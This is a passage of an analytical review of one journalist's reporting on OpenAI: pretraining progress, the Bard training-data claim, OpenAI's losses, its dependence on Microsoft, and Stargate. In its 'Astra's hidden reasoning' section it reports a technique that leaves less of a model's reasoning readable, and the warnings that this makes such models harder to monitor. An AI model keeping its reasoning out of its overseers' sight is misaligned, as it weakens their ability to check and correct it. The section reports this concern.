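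The released model was still better than "largely vanished" suggests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Part of that gain had already arrived with o1, so the comparison can't show how much o3 lost between December and April. But ChatGPT's customers did get a far stronger model than they had a year earlier.

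### Whether AI had hit a wall

The best test of the Orion story came two years later from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text after pretraining alone. The text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training.

OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other work done after pretraining. The figures strongly support the narrow claim, and they come from the company that had been pushing back against the story.

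The one exception he mentions, GPT-4.5, complicates a simple version of that claim. The model, code-named Orion, was larger than other models of the time and predicted text better. OpenAI's problem seems to have been that better prediction did not add enough usefulness to justify the model's size, not that pretraining had stopped working.

Pretraining progress then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text shrank by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

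Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments, which could distort the comparison if the company did not correct for it. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The figures come from one company, so they cannot show a slowdown in the whole industry.

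The speed-up may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati had found a company struggling with its pretraining runs, and their sources had partly mistaken that trouble for a limit of pretraining itself.

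Google's record supports the same conclusion. Its Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 on Epoch AI's capability index in November 2025, while GPT-5 Pro had scored 150 a month earlier. Google's researchers attributed much of the improvement to better pretraining, and The Information later ran a column called *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google’s Pretraining Prowess*. Google got past whatever difficulties it had in 2024 sooner than OpenAI did.

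The shortage of data was also a real problem, but not a fixed limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the best public data and the best public model design from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Companies were clearly getting more out of existing text. But the models in the experiment were tiny by commercial standards, and models that small never run short of text, so the results are better evidence about the quality of data than about running out of it.

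The broad reading, that AI in general was slowing down, has not held up well. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, which is when people were reading about the slowdown. Progress sped up on three of its four measures and was steady on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, the company whose pretraining had stalled. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

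Progress has not slowed since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

Readers who took the Orion story to mean that AI progress was slowing broadly were mostly reading it carelessly, but the GPT-5 story made that claim itself. Its subheading said that OpenAI's troubles "point to slowing AI progress across the industry". The story also said that researchers expected reinforcement learning to help overcome the slowdown, but by August 2025 reinforcement learning had been doing so for almost a year.

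### Google, DeepMind and Bard

In March 2023 The Information reported that Google's own AI researchers and those at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by the same parent company, had put aside a long rivalry to build a model called Gemini and catch up with OpenAI. Google confirmed the collaboration within weeks by merging the two groups, and it released Gemini that December.

Google contested the part about Bard, its chatbot at the time. The Information reported that a senior researcher, Jacob Devlin, had left Google after warning executives that the Bard team was using conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted on the site ShareGPT as training data. Google told The Verge that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT".

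This flatly denies the claim as most people understood it, but because it is in the present tense, it does not rule out that the team had used such data earlier and stopped, perhaps because of Devlin's warning. Only Google's training records, which are not public, could settle that. The confirmed merger suggests that the story's sources were well placed, but people who knew about the merger did not necessarily know what was in Bard's training data.

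### Astra's hidden reasoning

The first reasoning models wrote out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, which was an advantage for safety because people could read them. In September 2026 The Information reported, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra model more capable but would leave less of its reasoning visible. The technique, recurrent depth, runs a model's internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of the work happens in numbers that people cannot read directly.

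Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) linked the worry to the Hugging Face break-in less than two months earlier. According to Tech Brew, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was predicting where the technique leads, and Astra alone can't confirm that prediction. The report's more modest claim, that such models are harder to monitor, has better support, since OpenAI's chief scientist has said publicly that monitoring how AI thinks is getting harder.

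## How well did his reporting on money and computing power hold up?

Pretraining and reasoning models both need enormous computing power, and Efrati has reported on what OpenAI pays for it since 2023. These stories are easier to check than his stories about safety. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 have leaked, Microsoft has to tell its shareholders about its dealings with OpenAI, and satellite photographs show how many data-center buildings are finished.

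Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI's Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT* (The Information, May 2023) that OpenAI's loss had roughly doubled in 2022 as it trained its models and hired key employees from Google, citing three people with knowledge of the company's finances. The leaked figures don't go back to 2022, so they can't confirm this. Altman's associates also said he had talked privately about raising as much as $100 billion in the coming years. At the time, OpenAI's revenue was running at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The report about fundraising has held up well, since OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in 2026, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

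### The $5 billion loss

In July 2024 Efrati and Aaron Holmes published *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year* in The Information. They used internal financial data and people involved in the business to estimate the loss for a year that was only half over. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* gives the parts of the sum:

- nearly $4 billion to rent Microsoft's servers for inference, which means running trained models to answer users
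- up to $3 billion for training, including payments for data
- up to $1.5 billion for staff, of whom OpenAI had about 1,500

Together these come to $8.5 billion. Efrati and Holmes expected revenue of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, depending on second-half sales, so the loss would be between $4 billion and $5 billion, and the headline used the larger figure.

Two years later, Zitron (2026) published figures from OpenAI's accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Zitron is a harsh critic of AI companies, but the figures are OpenAI's own and auditors had checked them.

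| 2024 | Efrati and Holmes, July 2024 | Audited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.5–4.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Costs | Up to $8.5 billion | $12.48 billion |
| Operating loss | Up to $5 billion | $8.78 billion |
| Net loss | No estimate | $8.84 billion |
| Part of the net loss attributed to OpenAI | No estimate | $5.09 billion |

Efrati and Holmes were estimating an operating loss, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, and the actual loss was far bigger than their estimate. The figure in their 2024 headline nearly matches the last line of the accounts, but this is a coincidence because that line is a different measure.

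The $5.09 billion comes from two further steps. Interest and similar items changed the operating loss only slightly, to a net loss of $8.84 billion. OpenAI then attributed $3.74 billion of that loss to "noncontrolling members". Zitron found this entry unclear and wondered how OpenAI had removed the costs, but it is probably ordinary accounting. A company that controls a subsidiary includes all of the subsidiary's revenue and costs in its own accounts, even when outsiders own part of it, and then assigns those outsiders their share of the profit or loss. The outsiders here were presumably the investors and others with a stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm. If so, OpenAI had not removed any costs, only assigned part of the loss to these other owners.

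Efrati and Holmes put the costs about $4 billion too low, and OpenAI happened to assign almost the same amount of its loss to other people.

Most of the underestimate was in research and development, on which OpenAI spent $7.81 billion, according to its accounts. Efrati and Holmes had estimated only $4.5 billion for training and staff combined, so they were at least $3.3 billion too low even if all the staff costs belonged in that category. Their $4 billion estimate for inference was closer. OpenAI's remaining costs, including sales, marketing and administration, came to about $4.7 billion.

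Some of the gap may come from pay in shares, which uses no cash but counts as an expense in audited accounts. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note that a later breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 costs in The Information implied that the company broke even before research and development, but only if share pay was excluded. The breakdown also listed $300 million for marketing, while the accounts listed $1.11 billion. Sevilla and his co-authors suspect that OpenAI has sometimes counted computing for free users as marketing, which would explain how figures from inside the company can differ so much without anyone lying.

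Efrati and Holmes also wrote that, if their analysis was right, OpenAI would need more cash within about a year. It raised $6.6 billion that October. The analysis was useful for judging whether OpenAI could pay its bills, but it was about a third too low as a measure of what OpenAI's technology cost to develop and run.

### The accounts for 2025

OpenAI's own forecast went wrong in the same way the next year. According to *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025), OpenAI predicted sales of $13 billion, spending of $22 billion and a loss of $9 billion in documents it gave investors in the summer of 2025. The sales forecast was almost exactly right, but the accounts show costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

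The forecast looks better on a different measure. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, 赵's Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* report, cites people familiar with the matter who put the loss at about $8 billion, excluding share pay, computing covered by Microsoft credits, and other non-cash items. Figures leaked from inside a company often exclude such items, and Efrati and Holmes may well have been working from similar figures. Readers will keep being surprised by the difference when journalists call both measures a "loss".

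OpenAI's net loss for 2025 is even easier to misread. It was $60.35 billion, of which OpenAI attributed $38.53 billion to itself. Neither figure is a good measure of what the business costs to run, because the loss included a $41.55 billion charge for interests that investors could convert into shares. Accounting rules treated these interests as a debt that grew as the company's valuation rose. People familiar with the accounts told the *Financial Times* that they did not expect the charge to recur now that OpenAI has restructured.

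### OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft

OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its spending that year. Zitron reports that $10.59 billion of this went to research and development (mostly training models, he thinks), $6.05 billion to serving customers, and much smaller amounts to marketing and administration. Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million.

Microsoft's filings fit these figures well. They show $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. That is higher than $17.2 billion, but it covers a period six months later, and OpenAI's spending was rising fast. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the revenue reached $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

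The two companies have disclosed some of the terms behind these payments. Microsoft promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI and had paid $11.9 billion of it by June 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI also reportedly gives Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, though Sevilla and his co-authors note that neither company has publicly confirmed the rate. At that rate, Microsoft's share for 2025 would be about $2.6 billion, but Zitron's figures don't show whether the $17.2 billion includes it.

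Microsoft needs OpenAI too. 陆 estimates that OpenAI may supply about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Both companies have been trying to reduce their dependence on each other. In April 2026 they loosened the exclusive terms so that OpenAI could offer its models on other companies' platforms, and in June Microsoft released seven models of its own.

### Stargate

Efrati reported early on the biggest attempt to get OpenAI more computing power. In March 2024, Anissa Gardizy and Efrati reported in The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer called Stargate, with millions of chips, that could cost as much as $100 billion. They explained their sourcing unusually well. Three people who had been in the private talks described the project. The price came from one person who had spoken to Altman about it and another who had seen some of Microsoft's early cost estimates.

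Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed starting up the supercomputer in 2028 and expanding it by 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*. It could eventually need five gigawatts of power, several times what a large data center used then. Microsoft would probably pay for it, but one source said Microsoft's decision depended on whether OpenAI could greatly improve its AI. Gardizy and Efrati reported that Microsoft had not approved the plan.

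Microsoft never built that machine for OpenAI. In January 2025 Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce a venture with the same name, this time with SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, and Oracle, which rents out computing power. The partners said they would invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately.

Holmes, Gardizy and Efrati explained the change of partner that week in The Information article *Behind the OpenAI-Oracle Pact, an Elon Musk Threat Loomed*. They wrote that Altman was not getting enough server capacity from Microsoft, and that Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was close to Trump. A deal with Oracle could help with both problems. Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'* quotes their account of how OpenAI got its first site. Musk's company xAI had discussed a data center in Abilene, Texas, with Oracle and a small developer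 called Crusoe, but Musk decided to build his own elsewhere. Three people who worked on the deal said that Altman then "pounced", and that Oracle began developing the site for OpenAI in June 2024.

The reporting on the Abilene data center is the best-supported part of the Stargate coverage, because the data center exists. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks it using satellite images, permits and company statements. Workers began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was running by late September 2025. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November. OpenAI uses the chips there, which Oracle owns.

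The report about the venture's money has held up less well. Natasha Mascarenhas and Efrati wrote in The Information that Altman told some colleagues the day after the White House event that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, and that OpenAI would effectively hold 40% of the venture. Oracle and MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, would add a combined $7 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate*. That left $55 billion of the first $100 billion to raise, much of it from lenders.

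A year later the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centers. Gardizy reported this alone in The Information, so it is not part of Efrati's record. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* summarizes her story. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not finance billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

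The venture had no staff and no projects, so it had little use for $38 billion. Mascarenhas and Efrati may have reported Altman's words accurately, since the opening of their story attributes the figures to him. But their headline dropped the attribution and said that the two companies "Each Commit" the money. Altman was telling employees about a deal he had just announced with the president, and he had good reason to make it sound settled.

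None of this means that Stargate failed, because the name now covers OpenAI's data-center projects generally. SoftBank called it "a national buildout" when it announced five more sites with OpenAI and Oracle in September 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way in April at seven American sites, though only Abilene was running. Their planned capacity was more than nine gigawatts, almost twice what the original supercomputer might have needed. In November Texas approved a gas power plant of nearly 2.6 gigawatts for the site in Shackelford County, according to Thomas (2026), in the *Cleanview Newsletter*.

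| | March 2024 plan | Abilene, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Up to $100 billion | About $31 billion |
| Power | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 0.8 gigawatts for the computers |
| Start | 2028 | September 2025 |
| Main backer | Probably Microsoft | Oracle, which owns the chips |

Gardizy and Efrati were right that OpenAI wanted computing power on a scale that seemed absurd in early 2024. Nearly everything else in the plan they described turned out differently, including the partner and the single giant machine, but they had not promised that the plan wouldn't change.

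OpenAI's plans were still changing in 2026. In March it dropped an expansion of Abilene, saying it would put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the neighboring site. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* reported that OpenAI would rent its computing power instead of owning data centers, and now expected to spend about $600 billion on it through 2030. The article called this a sharp drop from an earlier pledge of $1.4 trillion, but that pledge ran to 2033, so the annual drop is from about $175 billion to perhaps $120 billion. OpenAI's demand for computing power doesn't appear to have fallen, since in August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

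### Other AI companies

Efrati's signed work on the rest of the industry is mostly in columns. Around the middle of 2025, he wrote in The Information that "AI native" startups had passed $15 billion in annualized revenue, meaning their recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. The figure is plausible if he was counting both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue passed $1 billion a month that July. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 listed revenue of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, or about $5.6 billion a year. The two companies' combined annualized revenue would have been above $17 billion by that autumn.

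He also wrote about the possible effects of Meta's deal with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Meta hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work. In early 2025, Efrati and Palazzolo reported in The Information that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had named her startup. Murati introduced it publicly in February as Thinking Machines Lab.

### Doubts about AI spending

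In *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*, published in The Information in late 2025, Efrati and Sri Muppidi wrote that popular internet services such as Amazon, Uber and Netflix had usually found a way to make money after years of losses. They said OpenAI had an audience of similar size, but its investors were taking a risk "as unprecedented as OpenAI's costs".

The accounts support the comparison with Uber. Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, by Sevilla and his co-authors' count. OpenAI's operating losses for 2024 and 2025 alone totaled $29.7 billion. The $350 billion in the headline may have been too low, since OpenAI later projected $600 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same years.

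Sevilla and his co-authors estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model and spent about $4 billion on the computing to serve users, leaving about $2 billion before staff and other costs. But OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release, and competitors caught up too quickly for GPT-5 to earn that back. Sevilla and his co-authors don't think this is fatal, since investors often accept losses from a company whose revenue is tripling every year. Such losses do become fatal if each new model costs more to develop than the last one earns, and nobody outside these companies can yet tell when that will stop. OpenAI's own documents predicted an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and positive cash flow only in 2029 or 2030.

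Efrati raised the same doubt himself in a forum post, one of the few opinions on AI he has published. When Nvidia became the world's most valuable company, he wrote that AI computing and the investments in it were real, but asked whether there was "a problematic gap" between the hundreds of billions of dollars invested and the resulting revenue or savings.

OpenAI's accounts can support either answer. Its revenue grew by $9.4 billion in 2025 while its costs grew by $21.5 billion, so the gap he asked about got wider. But OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue that year, down from $3.37 in 2024, and if it keeps improving at that rate, it will eventually make a profit.

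The large sums that other technology companies now earn from AI are weaker evidence than they look. Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in one quarter, but most of that was a cost to OpenAI, which still relies on investors to cover much of its spending.
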